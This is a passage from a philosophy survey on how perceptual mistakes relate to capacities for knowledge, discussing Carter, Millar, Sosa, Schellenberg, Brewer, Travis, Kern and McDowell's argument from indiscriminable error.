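Carter's example of a chess player who draws fifty games against Garry Kasparov is meant to make the success thesis look absurd. Millar can reply that in each game the player exercised an ability to hold Kasparov to a draw. Carter's other examples are harder to answer this way because the person has no need to do what he is able to do.

In one example, a schoolboy has to show that he can pole-vault ten feet. A rival tells him that the bar will be at thirteen, so he sets it there and clears it. His coach would be foolish to ask him for a ten-foot jump as well. Carter concludes that the boy exercised his ability to clear ten feet by clearing thirteen. In another example, from the novel *Ender's Game*, the hero uses his ability to win simulated battles to win a battle that turns out to be real. In a third, a spy is hiding his knowledge of Basque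 from interrogators who have a brain scanner. Whenever he glimpses a Basque word at the edge of his vision, he looks away before he can read it. Carter thinks that the spy exercises his ability to understand Basque by preventing himself from understanding it.

To explain how this is possible, Carter holds fixed a person's underlying skill and her condition at the time. By doing one thing, she exercises her ability to do another if she would succeed at the second in most nearby situations where she has the same skill and condition, the circumstances are suitable, and she tries. On the day he cleared thirteen feet, the boy would easily have cleared ten.

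The birdwatcher passes this test at dusk, since with the same skill and alertness she would have recognised a goldfinch in daylight. But she would also pass it if she had looked at a pigeon and called it a pigeon. Carter accepts some surprising results. He says that when he raises his eyebrows at the television news, he exercises his ability to annoy his father, who isn't there. He thinks this sounds false only because it is usually irrelevant. That explanation doesn't work for the pigeon, because it seems plainly wrong to say that she exercised her ability to recognise goldfinches. Carter's best reply draws on his remark that Ender's skill at simulated battles was actually producing what he did in the real one. If her goldfinch skill played no part in what she said about the pigeon, she did not exercise it. But then the cause of her judgement determines which ability she exercised, while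 facts about how she would have done elsewhere determine only whether she has the ability.

Millar also has an answer to the pole-vaulter example. He allows that doing one thing can be evidence of an ability to do another. The coach does not need a second jump because he already has excellent evidence, and this explains the example as well as Carter's account does. Similarly, the spy exercised an ability to spot Basque words by their shape, which falls short of understanding them. In any case, none of these people made the kind of mistake the birdwatcher made. Each succeeded at something, and the question was which other abilities he exercised in doing so.

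A stronger objection concerns time. Following Zeno Vendler, Carter distinguishes running from running a mile. Someone who has run for half an hour was running throughout, but someone who has run a mile in four minutes did not run a mile in each minute. If exercising the ability to run a mile means having run one, it is hard to say when during the four minutes she exercised it. Millar could reply that she is exercising it from the first step, because she is already running a mile. But she is also running a mile if she trips in the third minute and never finishes. In that case she exercised the ability without doing what it is an ability to do, which the success thesis rules out. The argument has less force against recognising, which Vendler classed with spotting and finding. These happen at a moment, so they cannot fail partway through.

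Carter adds that athletes improve by practising in conditions so hard that they often fail. If failed attempts do not exercise an ability, then exercising an ability has little to do with improving it. Byrne's example of pilots suggests a reply. A trainee makes some safe landings before she has the ability to land safely, so people learn by doing things that do not exercise the ability they are trying to gain.

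Heering (2024) argues in *Failure and Success in Agency* that when we spill water while pouring it or misremember a line of a poem, we can only understand the mishap as a subpar exercise of our ability to pour or to recite. Suppose a man recites a sonnet and gets one word wrong, but the wrong word fits the metre and means nearly the same as the right one. He could hardly have come so close without the ability to recite the sonnet. Millar can say that the man exercised an ability to recite each of the other lines, but that doesn't explain why he said what he did in the line with the mistake.

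The same is true of the birdwatcher. She thought "goldfinch" rather than "sparrow" because she had learnt to look for yellow on the wing, and somebody who knew nothing about finches could not have made her mistake. In *Mistakes as revealing and as manifestations of competence*, Morales Carbonell develops Catherine Elgin's claim that some mistakes mark significant achievements in knowing. The paper's motto is Ernst Mach's remark that "knowledge and error flow from the same mental sources". Millar can agree that the birdwatcher drew on her training at dusk, but he would deny that her training by itself amounts to an ability to recognise goldfinches.

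### Sosa's skill, shape and situation

Carter borrows the distinction between skill and condition from Sosa, who divides a complete competence into three parts. An archer, for example, has a skill, also called the seat of her competence, which she keeps even when she is asleep. She must also be in the right shape, which means awake, alert and not drugged, and in the right situation, with a bow, unbroken arrows, enough light and no gale. She has the skill if she would hit the target reliably enough when she tried in the right shape and situation. She can still have it if she sometimes misses in those conditions, or if she would always miss under water.

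This explains part of the dispute about the birdwatcher. At dusk she had her skill and was in good shape, but her situation was poor. She therefore lacked the complete competence and cannot have exercised it, as Millar would expect, though she did exercise the skill, as McDowell would expect. Two people could agree about everything that happened even if one used "ability" for the skill and the other used it for the complete competence.

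Sosa and Millar would still disagree about a failure in which nothing is missing. Suppose the birdwatcher is wide awake and the siskin is three metres away in full daylight, but she still takes it for a goldfinch. Sosa allows that she exercised her competence, because a competence only has to be reliable. A well-chosen basketball shot that misses can be as skilful as one that goes in, provided it came from a disposition that succeeds often enough in such conditions. Millar has to say that she did not exercise her ability. Carter points out that the threefold division does not settle the matter, since someone could accept it and still think that exercising a competence requires success.

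The division also leaves some choice about where to place a fault. For Sosa, the right conditions for a performance are those in which people mainly value doing it well. The owner of a garden feeder wants to identify her birds in daylight, so if she mistakes one for another at dusk, the fault lies in the situation. A warden who counts finches as they come in to roost has to identify them at dusk, so the same mistake may show a lack of skill.

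### Schellenberg's capacities without an object

Schellenberg (2017), in *Perceptual Capacities, Knowledge, and Gettier Cases*, starts from simpler capacities than the capacity to recognise goldfinches. Her view, capacitism, holds that to perceive is to employ capacities whose function is to discriminate and single out particulars, such as objects, events and instances of colours. Someone who sees a green book on a red desk discriminates its green from the red around it and so singles out the book.

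Schellenberg compares Percy, who sees a white cup, with Hallie, who hallucinates one. Both employ the same perceptual capacities, but Percy singles out a cup and Hallie singles out nothing, although she can't tell that her case is different. Schellenberg thinks we can understand Hallie's capacities only by what they do when they work, so she gives the good case priority, as McDowell does. Unlike him, she thinks the two cases share something substantial, the employment of the capacities, and therefore rejects disjunctivism.

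The shared element gives both Percy and Hallie what she calls phenomenal evidence, evidence that comes with the way things seem. Percy also has factive evidence, which he could have only if the cup were there. His evidence supports both the general belief that there is a white cup and the belief about a particular cup, "that cup is white". Hallie's evidence supports only the general belief, and not strongly enough for knowledge.

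According to Schellenberg, nothing is wrong with Hallie's perceptual system, and the only problem is that her surroundings do not contain the cup. That is an odd claim if a fever is causing the hallucination, because a fever is a fault in what Sosa calls Hallie's shape, and it would remain even if there were a white cup on her desk. Schellenberg can still hold that Hallie employs the same capacities, but the missing cup is not enough to explain why they fail.

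Kelp (2023), in *How to be a capacitist*, finds a more general problem. Capacitism is supposed to explain knowledge in terms of capacities, but people also have a capacity for wishful thinking, and using it successfully doesn't give them knowledge. We first have to separate good capacities from bad ones, which Kelp does by what they have the function of producing. Singling out particulars can't be the function of all good capacities, because we don't do that when we draw an inference or take somebody's word for something. Kelp thinks the only serious candidates are producing true belief and producing knowledge.

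Each option creates a problem for Schellenberg. If good capacities are capacities to know, we cannot use them to define knowledge without going in a circle. If they are capacities to believe truly, they succeed even when the belief is true by luck. Philosophers call a justified true belief that isn't knowledge a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier. In one of Kelp's examples, a man looks at a red object in light that makes it look green to everyone else. He is unknowingly wearing contact lenses that make what looks green to others look red to him, so he correctly believes that the object is red. He employed a capacity to single out red things and did single one out, but he doesn't know its colour.

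Schellenberg could reply that he did not employ the capacity *successfully*, because two accidents produced the match. But if success requires more than picking out the right thing, she needs to say what else it requires, and she wanted to avoid answering "picking it out in a way that gives knowledge".

Kelp's repair is to ask when inquiry, the activity of finding things out, has reached its aim. He imagines a geologist whom a buyer has hired to find out whether a mine still contains diamonds. Her team brings back stones that pass every test, so she concludes that the mine still has diamonds and flies home. The stones are perfect fakes that the seller planted, but there are real diamonds in a hidden corner. Her belief is true and she has good evidence for it, yet the buyer can insist that she go back to work under the old contract. Kelp infers that inquiry aims at knowledge, and so that good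 capacities are capacities to know.

The example may depend too much on the contract. The buyer hired her to *find out* about the diamonds, and nobody finds something out without coming to know it, so a defender of true belief could say that her job required more than inquiry in general requires. If Kelp is right, though, capacitism loses its definition of knowledge and comes close to the views of McDowell and Miracchi, on which people exercise a capacity to know even when they do not end up knowing.

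### Where each view puts the birdwatcher's mistake

Suppose a woman mistakes a siskin for a goldfinch at dusk. McDowell and Kern think she exercised her capacity to recognise goldfinches, but defectively, because of the dusk. Millar thinks she was not exercising that ability, so it was not at fault. On his view, her error was to judge from a look that siskins and goldfinches share in that light. Sosa and Carter find nothing wrong with her skill and put the fault in her situation.

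Schellenberg's answer depends on which capacities perception includes, and Kelp notes that she is neutral about this. The birdwatcher differs from Hallie in that she did single out a bird and the yellow on its wing. If there is also a perceptual capacity to single out goldfinches, it failed. If perception includes only capacities to single out colours, shapes and the like, all her perceptual capacities may have succeeded, and the mistake was in what she concluded. On Kelp's repaired view, the birdwatcher failed to know, and she would also have failed if the bird had been a goldfinch that she could not have told from a siskin. A capacity for true belief would have succeeded in that case.

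The views differ more sharply if the mistake has a different cause. Suppose the light was good but she had never learnt what siskins look like. For Sosa the fault is now in her skill, and for Kern it is an imperfection in how far she has developed her capacity. For Millar, if siskins are common in her garden and she can't tell them from goldfinches, she is not reliable enough to have the ability, so she did not know that the morning's bird was a goldfinch either, although it was one.

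### Explanation and justification

If the birdwatcher exercised one capacity on both occasions, that capacity helps to explain both why she knew in the morning and why she went wrong at dusk. Millar can say that her eyes and training help to explain both, and denies only that her ability does. But this leaves him with less to say about what the ability explains. Byrne observes that a pilot can land safely by a fluke, so we learn something when we are told that she did it by exercising her ability. Since nobody recognises a robin by a fluke, and on Millar's view recognising a robin is the same thing as exercising the ability to recognise robins, citing the ability seems to add little. Millar replies that the ability is general, and that we can test for it with other robins. Byrne grants this but suggests that we could speak instead of a general ability to judge correctly, which the apprentice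 gardener lacked. That ability would be more distinct from the knowledge it explains.

The birdwatcher's training contributed to both judgements, but this shared cause does not explain why the later one is a mistake. Austin, Oderberg and Hill (2025), in *On the Nature of Mistakes in Nature*, find a similar difficulty with the mistakes of organisms in general. They argue that even a theory that treats powers as basic does not seem able to account for mistakes, and they turn to causal feedback and to what it is for an organism to flourish. McDowell and Kern already have a standard for calling the judgement a mistake, since they define the capacity by its success and count the failure as an exercise of it. Millar has to get the standard from elsewhere, perhaps from the fact that a judgement is correct only if it is true.

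The views also differ over whether a false belief can be justified. Miracchi discusses a thought experiment that Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen published in 1983, in which a powerful demon secretly makes its victims' perception, memory and reasoning unreliable. Many people think the victims would be as justified in their beliefs as we are. Anyone who thinks the victims still exercise their capacities can say that exercising them justifies their beliefs. Schellenberg applies this reasoning to Hallie, whose belief has some justification because she has phenomenal evidence for it.

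For Millar, someone is justified in believing something only if she believes it for an adequate reason, which must be a fact she knows. A false belief can meet this condition. The birdwatcher might know that every finch at her feeder for ten years had been a goldfinch, and infer that this one was too. But she inferred nothing at dusk, and her ability to recognise goldfinches was not at work. Phillips reports that Millar thinks a hallucinating person's judgement may be reasonable, but only because it is for her just as if she were seeing the thing. Millar could say the same of the birdwatcher. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge-First Theories of Justification* surveys attempts to explain justification in terms of knowledge, and includes a related distinction between justified and merely excused belief. It ends with the question of how far those attempts have begun to repeat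 the older struggle with Gettier cases.

Exercising a capacity can't be enough to justify a belief. A birdwatcher who mistakes a siskin for a goldfinch after barely glancing at it in bright sunshine exercises a capacity as much as one who makes the same mistake after looking carefully at dusk, but her belief seems less justified. Fix's distinction between internal and external imperfections could help, because a false belief might be justified when only something external, like the light, spoiled the exercise. Millar could draw a similar line by asking whether it was reasonable for a birdwatcher to rely on how the bird looked. He would then have to explain what made this reasonable for the careful birdwatcher at dusk without appealing to the exercise of her ability to recognise goldfinches.

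## Error as a misleading appearance in a successful exercise

A straight stick half in water looks bent to anyone with good eyesight, because light changes direction at the surface. If someone then believes that the stick is bent, we can say that her sight worked as it should and that she was wrong because of how the stick looked, or because of how she interpreted that appearance. The same description fits the shopper who took a blue scarf for a green one under tinted lamps. On this account, unlike McDowell's or Millar's, the shopper exercised a capacity successfully and still formed a false belief.

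Defenders of this view disagree about the source of the error. Some attribute it to the experience, in which a person sees a thing that looks like something else. Others attribute it to her judgement, which can be wrong even when the experience was enough for her to judge correctly.

### Epicurus and Descartes

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, held that all perceptions are true and that falsehood comes from the opinions we add to them. A square tower, for example, looks round from far away. The Epicureans thought that we see things through thin films of atoms that stream off their surfaces, and that the corners of the tower's films wear away as they travel through the air. The film that reaches the eye is rounded, so the perception is true. The mistake is to believe that the tower itself is round, and a person can correct it by walking closer.

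Epicurus keeps every perception true by limiting what it is true of. If sight is accurate only about the film that reaches the eye, someone who looks at the tower has not yet learnt its shape. She has to form an opinion about the shape, and that opinion can be false.

Descartes, in his Fourth Meditation (1641), also distinguishes two powers. The intellect presents ideas to us, and the will affirms or denies them. Neither is faulty in itself, but the will extends further than the intellect, and we go wrong when we affirm something we do not clearly understand. Descartes thinks a person who does this is at fault even if she happens to be right. He also has a theological reason for trusting these powers, since a God who is no deceiver would not have given him a faculty that goes wrong when he uses it correctly. Bennett discusses how some philosophers of the period tried to explain why reason,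 properly used, can never lead from truth to falsity. He doubts anyone now thinks a human faculty is infallible in this way.

Descartes's advice is to withhold judgement until the matter is clear. A bookkeeper can follow it by checking each step of a sum, but the shopper had no reason to hesitate, because the scarf's colour seemed clear to her. Descartes recognised a similar problem in the Sixth Meditation. People with dropsy, a disease in which the body retains water, feel thirsty when drinking would harm them, so the feeling misleads them before they have judged anything. He explains that their nerves stir the brain as a dry throat normally does. He thinks it is still best for this motion in the brain to cause thirst, because it usually occurs when we need to drink.

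### Austin and Travis on silent senses

In *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962), J. L. Austin rejected the idea that our senses deceive us. He called them "dumb", meaning that they do not tell us anything, true or false. Eyes make no statements, so they cannot lie as a witness can. If someone disguises a church as a barn, Austin says, a passer-by sees a church that looks like a barn. She may believe that it is a barn, but we need not suppose that she saw something other than the church.

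Charles Travis has developed this into a theory of perception. Wilson (2014) explains in *Perception*, a review of Travis's collected essays, that for Travis judgement and belief are representational but perceptual experience is not. An experience would be representational if it presented things to a person as being a certain way, correctly or incorrectly. Many philosophers would say that the shopper's experience represented the scarf as green and was therefore false. Travis would say that it simply presented her with the scarf, in that light, and that she had to judge its colour herself. The experience could still mislead her, just as dark clouds can mislead a walker into expecting rain without representing that it will rain.

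Travis's argument depends on what "looks" means. Anyone who thinks that experiences represent things has to explain how we recognise what a given experience represents, and the natural answer is that we go by how things look. A blog post, *On McDowell's response to Travis' 'The silence of the senses'* (2017), quotes Travis's remark that it would be cheating if "looks green" just meant "is represented as green". Looks would then not help us identify what the experience represents. So "looks" must have one of its ordinary senses, and Travis thinks that neither of the main ones will work.

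In one sense, to look a certain way is to resemble something. Under the lamps, the blue scarf resembles a green scarf in daylight, but it also resembles any other blue scarf under the same lamps. Resemblance alone does not determine which of these the experience represents it as being. In another sense, we say that it looks as if a woman is going to miss her bus. This singles out one claim, but we arrive at it by thinking about the evidence, so it belongs to judgement. In a 2013 lecture in Dublin, McDowell disputed Travis's remark about cheating.

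According to Vinci's review of the essay collection *In the Light of Experience*, Travis and McDowell both think that we see things, not propositions, and that seeing them gives us reasons for belief. In Travis's example, someone watches Sid eating peanuts and judges that he is eating peanuts. Travis thinks that she sees a particular event, and that only her judgement brings it under a general description. McDowell thinks that the seeing could not then give her a reason for the judgement, because nothing would connect the two unless her experience already involved concepts.

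Gersel and Jensen (2018), in the collection's *Introduction*, make a comparison that helps Travis. Milk provides nutrition by being nutritious, while a milkman provides it by making milk available. Experience might provide reasons in the milkman's way. The reason would then be the event of Sid's eating, and seeing would make that event available to the watcher. Her experience would not need to represent anything to bear on what she should believe. This does not fully answer McDowell, because the watcher still has to recognise the event as one of eating peanuts.

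If Travis is right, all false belief about what we see comes from judgement. But a straight stick in water still looks bent to people who know that it is straight and judge accordingly. Travis needs to explain what these people are still experiencing.

### Brewer on the Müller-Lyer lines

Brewer (2007) gives an explanation of this kind in *Perception and its objects*. On what he calls the Object View, the basic character of an experience comes from the physical object it presents. He contrasts this with the Content View, on which that character comes from how the experience represents the object. Illusions seem to support the Content View, because its defenders can say that in an illusion we see a real object and represent it falsely.

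Brewer tests both views on the Müller-Lyer diagram, which consists of two equal lines with short hashes at their ends. The line with inward hashes looks shorter than the line with outward ones. If our experience is false, Brewer argues, we need to say how the lines would have to be for it to be true. The first might be shorter than it is, or the second longer, or both, and we would also need to say by how much. He thinks any choice would be arbitrary. A defender of the Content View could reply that we see one line as a little longer without seeing it as any exact amount longer. Brewer thinks they would then have to give up their usual explanation of how experience differs from thought, which is that experience is more finely detailed.

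He also considers the endpoints. Each of the four seems to look to be where it is. But those positions fix the lengths of the lines, so an experience that represented the endpoints correctly and the lines as unequal would represent something impossible. This is perhaps compatible with the Content View, since people can look at a drawing of an impossible staircase without noticing any inconsistency. It is still strange to say this about someone looking straight at a simple diagram in good light.

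Brewer's own explanation starts from perspective drawing, in which a long line far away and a short line close by can look the same length on the page. The Müller-Lyer diagram resembles such a pair, with the longer line behind the page and the shorter one in front of it. A viewer can therefore intelligibly take its lines to be unequal, and for Brewer this is what it is for them to look unequal. More generally, a thing looks green when it has "visually relevant similarities" with paradigms of green, the examples we rely on to understand the word. Two things are similar in this way if they share enough of the properties that matter to the physical process of vision, such as the light they send to the viewer. Brewer cannot explain this similarity by saying that we represent the two things alike, because that would rely on the Content View.

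He applies the idea to a piece of white chalk in red light. The chalk looks red because it reflects light similar to what red things reflect in normal conditions. The blue scarf looks green under the lamps for the same reason.

Anil Gupta objected that this makes things look too many ways. White chalk in red light resembles itself, so it should look white-in-red-light and therefore white. A red piece of chalk in daylight resembles it too, so that piece should also look white, which is absurd. In reply, Brewer distinguishes two senses of "looks". A thing *thinly* looks red if it has the relevant similarities with red things, and *thickly* looks red if those similarities are also salient to the viewer. White chalk in red light thinly looks both red and white-in-red-light, but normally only its similarity to red things is salient. The other similarity can become salient when, for example, someone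 who knows about the lighting has to pick the white piece out of a box of coloured chalks.

This lets Brewer separate looks from judgements. Someone who has just measured the Müller-Lyer lines no longer judges them unequal, but they still thickly look unequal to her because their likeness to unequal lines is still salient to her. Conversely, a paranoid person may judge that everything around him is deadly, though only a few things look deadly.

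Brewer's view is a form of naive realism, which treats perceiving as a relation to the things themselves. Byrne and Green observe that illusions never involve perceptual error if naive realism is true, and they argue that Brewer's attempt to explain away the apparent error fails. The dynamic Ebbinghaus illusion, in which an object of constant size appears to grow and shrink, seems hard for him to explain. If the object is a golf ball, it isn't obvious what it has in common with a ball that is changing size. Brewer could say that the relevant similarity includes the ball's surroundings. But if he counts a similarity as relevant whenever the visual system responds to two scenes alike, his explanation begins to depend on how the system interprets the light. Defenders of the Content View would say that this interpretation is a false representation.

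### The wine taster

In Longworth's example, a drinker takes a Haut-Médoc Cabernet for an Aconcagua Cabernet, and the error lies only in her judgement. Longworth bases the example on Austin's remark that if I sometimes mistake one thing for another, it doesn't follow that nobody could tell them apart, or even that I couldn't. Longworth extends the remark from things to experiences, so the drinker's experience may settle what the wine is even though she misjudges it.

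A taster's experience may settle which wine she is drinking even if she names the wrong one. Suppose she remembers the taste on the way home, pays more attention to it, and corrects herself without another sip. She has reached the right answer from the same experience, which suggests that her first mistake was in her judgment. This is less clear if she is a beginner, because training may change how wine tastes to people as well as what they say about it. If so, a beginner's experience might fit several wines equally well.

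The example shows how a false judgement can be based on an experience that guarantees a truth. The experience guarantees that the wine is a Haut-Médoc, but the drinker made a different claim. So such an experience does not guarantee every judgement based on it, and knowledge requires more than a good experience. Longworth suggests two ways to describe what the drinker lacks. We could distinguish a strict kind of grounding, which knowledge requires, from a looser kind that is compatible with error. Or we could say that her judgement was based on her experience but not grounded in it.

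If we explain the mistake this way, her sense of taste was not at fault, but we still have to explain her judgement. Either she exercised her capacity to identify wines badly, as McDowell and Kern would say, or she did not exercise it, as Millar would say. The judgemental version of the misleading-appearance account is therefore incomplete without one of its rivals, unless its defenders can identify another power that worked well and another step at which the error arose.

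### Leddington on what went wrong with the putt

In *Fallibility for Infallibilists*, Jason Leddington (2018) asks how infallibilists can explain mistakes. He uses "infallibilism" for the view that knowledge requires conclusive grounds. Infallibilists can accept that people go wrong in trying to know things by perception, and Leddington thinks they must. He examines McDowell's explanation of how this is possible and concludes that it needs repair.

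McDowell and Leddington disagree about McDowell's example of a golfer. In an email to Leddington that Vinci quotes, McDowell wrote that when an excellent putter misses, something must have been off in what he did. Leddington agrees that something was off, but denies that it had to be in the exercise of the capacity. As Vinci explains Leddington's view, the golfer has a success-rate capacity, so he can miss without any defect in his putting. Leddington argues that if our perceptual capacities are like this, McDowell is not entitled to say that our evidence is infallible when things go right.

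Vinci finds no argument for the step from "imperfect capacity" to "success-rate capacity", except that Leddington himself favours the success-rate model. Millar accepts that skill at darts is a success-rate ability, but denies that our abilities to recognise things are. A success rate also explains little about a particular miss. If a golfer holes nine putts in ten, we know she will probably miss some, but we don't know why she missed this one.

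If Leddington is right about sight as well as putting, though, the shopper's exercising her capacity well would not guarantee that the scarf was green. She still could not *see* that the scarf was green unless it was, so McDowell could keep the conclusive warrant, but he would have to say that it comes from something more than her exercising her capacity well. That would be a serious loss for Kern, who thinks that the exercise is enough.

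Leddington ends with two ways of repairing infallibilism, one at the level of experience and the other at the level of judgement. Vinci describes the repair as distinguishing practices that generate knowledge from practices that only seem to. On that description, someone who makes a mistake was not engaged in the knowledge-generating practice, which is closer to Millar's view than to Brewer's.

### Hallucination

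A shopper who takes a blue scarf for green still sees a scarf. If she has a high fever and hallucinates a green scarf on an empty shelf, it is hard to name a capacity that she exercised successfully, because there is no scarf for her to see. Brewer accepts that his explanation of illusion doesn't apply here, since no object is present to resemble a green one. He thinks we can only describe a scene, such as a green scarf on a shelf, and say that the person cannot tell by introspection that she isn't seeing it.

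Some hallucinations cannot be explained by bad judgement either. Longworth considers one that a person could not distinguish, just by reflecting, from really seeing something. If she has only reflection to go on, she cannot rationally avoid believing that the thing is there. More care would not help her, although it would have helped the wine drinker. Longworth concludes that we have to explain her error by appealing to the nature of her experience, which does not guarantee any truth about her surroundings.

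One reply is that the hallucinating person does perceive something. The Epicureans said this about Orestes, who seemed to see the Furies after he had killed his mother. According to the sceptic Sextus Empiricus, they held that real images had affected his sight, and that his error was to believe that the Furies were solid bodies. Later philosophers similarly appealed to sense data, mental items that have whatever colours and shapes things appear to have. As Brewer explains, they argued that a person under an illusion is directly aware of a mental item, and then that everyone who sees anything must be too, because an illusion could match any experience. This makes the account of error completely general, but it also means that the shopper at the window is not directly aware of the scarf. Vinci suggests instead that we can see colours and shapes as well as objects, so someone who hallucinates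 a green scarf might still see green. Vinci would then need to explain where the green is, since nothing on the shelf is green.

Another reply is that the feverish shopper still knows how things seem to her. Longworth mentions the view that hallucinations guarantee truths about appearances, and the shopper would be right if she said "it looks to me as if there is a green scarf there". But shoppers want to know what the goods are like, not how things seem to them. If she succeeded in knowing her own experience, then her capacity to tell the colours of things did not succeed, and we still have to explain what happened to it.

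Millar describes a hallucination in similar words without supposing that the person perceives anything. According to Vinci, Millar thinks the person can say "it's just as if I see the sun setting over the ocean" without being committed to any inner feature that hallucinating and seeing have in common. Vinci doubts this, because one could hardly know that two situations are alike without recognising something they share. Heather Logue goes further than Millar and holds that a hallucination lacks phenomenal character, the characteristic feel of, say, something's looking yellow. This view fits badly with explaining error by appearances, because there would be no feel of green to mislead the feverish shopper.

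A defender of the misleading-appearance account seems better off giving up on explaining hallucinations and claiming to explain only illusions and hasty judgements. Brewer has already moved in this direction with the Hermann grid, an array of black squares separated by white channels, where pale grey patches seem to appear at the crossings. He thinks that we see the grid and hallucinate the patches as an effect of seeing it. If he is right, even a glance at a printed page can include both a successful exercise of sight and something that sight did not supply. But each illusion he reclassifies as a hallucination is one fewer that similarity explains, so he cannot do this in every difficult case.

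### One capacity or two

Brewer, Travis and Longworth's example all separate what a person perceives from what she judges. Kern objects to this separation. She argues against the two-capacity view, which *Kern, the Two-Capacity View, and Paradigmatic Exercises of Rationality* (2024) defines as the view that our capacity to gain knowledge by perception involves a capacity to perceive and a capacity to judge. Kern thinks perceptual experience and perceptual knowledge are acts of the same capacity, even when the experience falls short of knowledge.

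Kern's skiing example, which Longworth quotes, illustrates the idea. Jim is skiing short turns and straightens his legs explosively, because he has decided to do what good skiing requires at that moment. Kern thinks this is a single act, an exercise of Jim's capacity to ski, rather than a decision that comes from one capacity and a movement that comes from another. Similarly, when the shopper at the window sees that the scarf is green, she thereby knows that it is. She doesn't first have an experience of green and then decide what to make of it.

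Longworth doubts the role of decision in this picture. Kern extends that role to understanding speech, although she admits that we can't choose not to understand someone speaking a language we have mastered. Longworth thinks that such understanding comes directly from the capacity, without a decision, and that the same is true of recognising things and judging by the senses. This is also a problem for Descartes, who made every judgement an act of the will. It is less of a problem for Kern's claim that there is only one capacity, because if the shopper's judgement comes automatically as she looks, that is some reason to think that looking and judging are not separate acts.

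Dividing experience from judgement also raises a more general worry. If a person's experience is complete before she judges, then her knowledge consists of that experience plus a judgement that fits it. The wine drinker had the experience but not the fitting judgement. We then need to explain, without appealing to luck, what makes the two fit when a person knows. The conjunctivist has the same problem with appearance and fact.

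Defenders of two capacities can answer with cases in which experience and judgement occur at different times. Tegtmeyer (2024), in *Distinguishing Failed from Incomplete Knowledge*, describes a man who looked into a drawer yesterday without paying attention to whether it contained a hammer. Today he wonders whether it did, remembers what he saw, and comes to know that there was a hammer in the drawer. He seems to have perceived yesterday and judged today. Kern appears committed to calling yesterday's experience defective, but it is hard to see how a defective experience could be the basis for knowledge.

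Tegtmeyer suggests a reply on Kern's behalf. Something can be defective because it has failed or because it is incomplete. A dead tree is a failed tree, and an acorn is an incomplete one. The shopper's experience under the lamps was failed knowledge, because the lighting got in the way. The man's experience of the drawer was incomplete knowledge, which he completed by turning his attention to what he remembered. The experience came before the knowledge in time, but we understand it as an unfinished case of knowing, so knowledge still comes first in explanation.

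The comparison with the acorn is not entirely convincing. An acorn that never grows has fallen short of what acorns are for. But suppose the man was looking for a screwdriver yesterday, found it, and never thought about hammers again. His look into the drawer achieved everything he wanted. On Tegtmeyer's proposal, it was also incomplete knowledge of the hammer, and presumably of the number of screws in the corner and the colour of the lining. Kern could accept this, since such incompleteness is no fault. Still, it is simpler to say that he saw the contents of the drawer and used only some of what he saw.

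*Kern, the Two-Capacity View, and Paradigmatic Exercises of Rationality* replies to Kern more directly. It gives reasons to doubt the second of the three steps in her argument against the two-capacity view, offers a way to resist the third, and questions her idea of a paradigmatic exercise of reason. That idea is central to her position because she defines a rational capacity by its paradigmatic exercise. Experience and judgement arrive together when someone sees that a scarf is green, but they are easier to separate if the paradigm is instead a judge weighing what several witnesses saw.

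The Müller-Lyer lines may be the best case for the two-capacity view. Someone who has measured the lines judges correctly that they are equal, but they still look unequal to her, so the look and the judgement can't be a single act. Kern could say that her looking is a defective exercise of the capacity for knowledge and her measuring a good one. But nothing is wrong with the light or her eyes, and she is not being careless, so Kern would have to count the diagram itself as the hindrance. The two-capacity view avoids this difficulty, but its defenders have to accept that the capacity that succeeded here is one for seeing lines, and that seeing them successfully is not enough to know how long they are.

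## Whether being fallible leaves us unable to tell when we know

Anyone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines knows not to trust how they look, but the shopper under the tinted lamps has no such warning. However carefully she examines the blue scarf there, it will still look green. McDowell accepts that every perceptual capacity can fail in this way. Some philosophers go further and infer that even at the window she cannot tell whether the scarf's look is misleading, and so does not know its colour.

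### The argument from indiscriminable error

Even if the shopper's warrant at the window is conclusive, it may be no use to her if she cannot tell that she has it. The blog post *Short extract from McDowell Perception as a Capacity for Knowledge* reproduces the pages in which McDowell raises this objection to his own view. In numbered steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Perceptual capacities can have defective exercises that nobody, however careful, would recognise as defective at the time.
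2. If someone cannot tell during a defective exercise that it is not a sound one, then she cannot tell during a sound exercise that it is not a defective one.
3. So even when her exercise is sound, it is, for all she knows, defective.
4. If her exercise is, for all she knows, defective, then she does not know what it seems to show her.
5. So nobody knows anything about their surroundings by perception.

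Many philosophers would reject premise 4 because they deny the KK thesis, which holds that if someone knows something, she knows that she knows it. A dog can know where its bowl is without any opinion about how well its eyes are working, and perhaps people can too. But McDowell wants the shopper to be able to back up her belief by saying "I can see that it's green", and she needs to know that she can see it to do that. So he rejects premise 2 instead.

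### The sober and the drunk

Premise 2 is open to doubt because a person tells two situations apart while she is in one of them, and she may be better at it in one than in the other. The premise sounds obvious because likeness is symmetric. If the blue scarf under the lamps looks like a green scarf at the window, then the green scarf looks like the blue one.

Bernard Williams made this point in his 1978 book on Descartes. Soteriou (2017) explains in *Dreams, agency, and judgement* that Williams distinguishes being able to tell that something is so when it is from being able to tell that it is not so when it isn't. People can have the second ability without the first. A very drunk person may be unable to tell that she is not sober, but a sober person can tell that she is not very drunk. Similarly, nobody in a dreamless sleep can tell that she is in one, but it doesn't follow that someone who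 is awake can't tell that she isn't. Premise 2 is therefore false as a general principle.

Williams used the asymmetry against scepticism based on dreams. He thought it absurd to suppose that a dreamer rationally considers whether she is awake and gets the answer wrong because her experiences mislead her. He thought dreaming was more like being drugged, in that it takes away her ability to reach rational conclusions. If so, her failure to tell that she is dreaming is no evidence about what she can tell when she is awake.

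In a blog post, Crocker (2019) imagines a critic who says that this begs the question. The critic argues that a person who relies on her waking judgement assumes it is unimpaired, but a dreamer would assume the same, so an honest inquirer has to take both possibilities equally seriously. Crocker concedes that he cannot simply assume he is unimpaired. The criticism is fair if someone offers the asymmetry as proof that he is awake, but less damaging if he offers it only as a counterexample to premise 2, since the sceptic proposed that premise and has to defend it.

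A more serious difficulty is that the shopper is not drunk. Her judgement is as good under the lamps as at the window, and she draws a sensible conclusion from how the scarf looks. Soteriou mentions the related intuition that dreams raise a sceptical problem and dreamless sleep does not, although we cannot detect either while we are in it. The difference seems to be that dreams are misleading. He uses this against Sosa, who agrees with Williams about the asymmetry but thinks that a dreamer only imagines having experiences and beliefs. If nothing really seems to the dreamer to be so, it is hard to see why dreaming should worry us more than dreamless sleep. The shopper's mistake is worrying in the way that dreams are, because the blue scarf really does look green to her.

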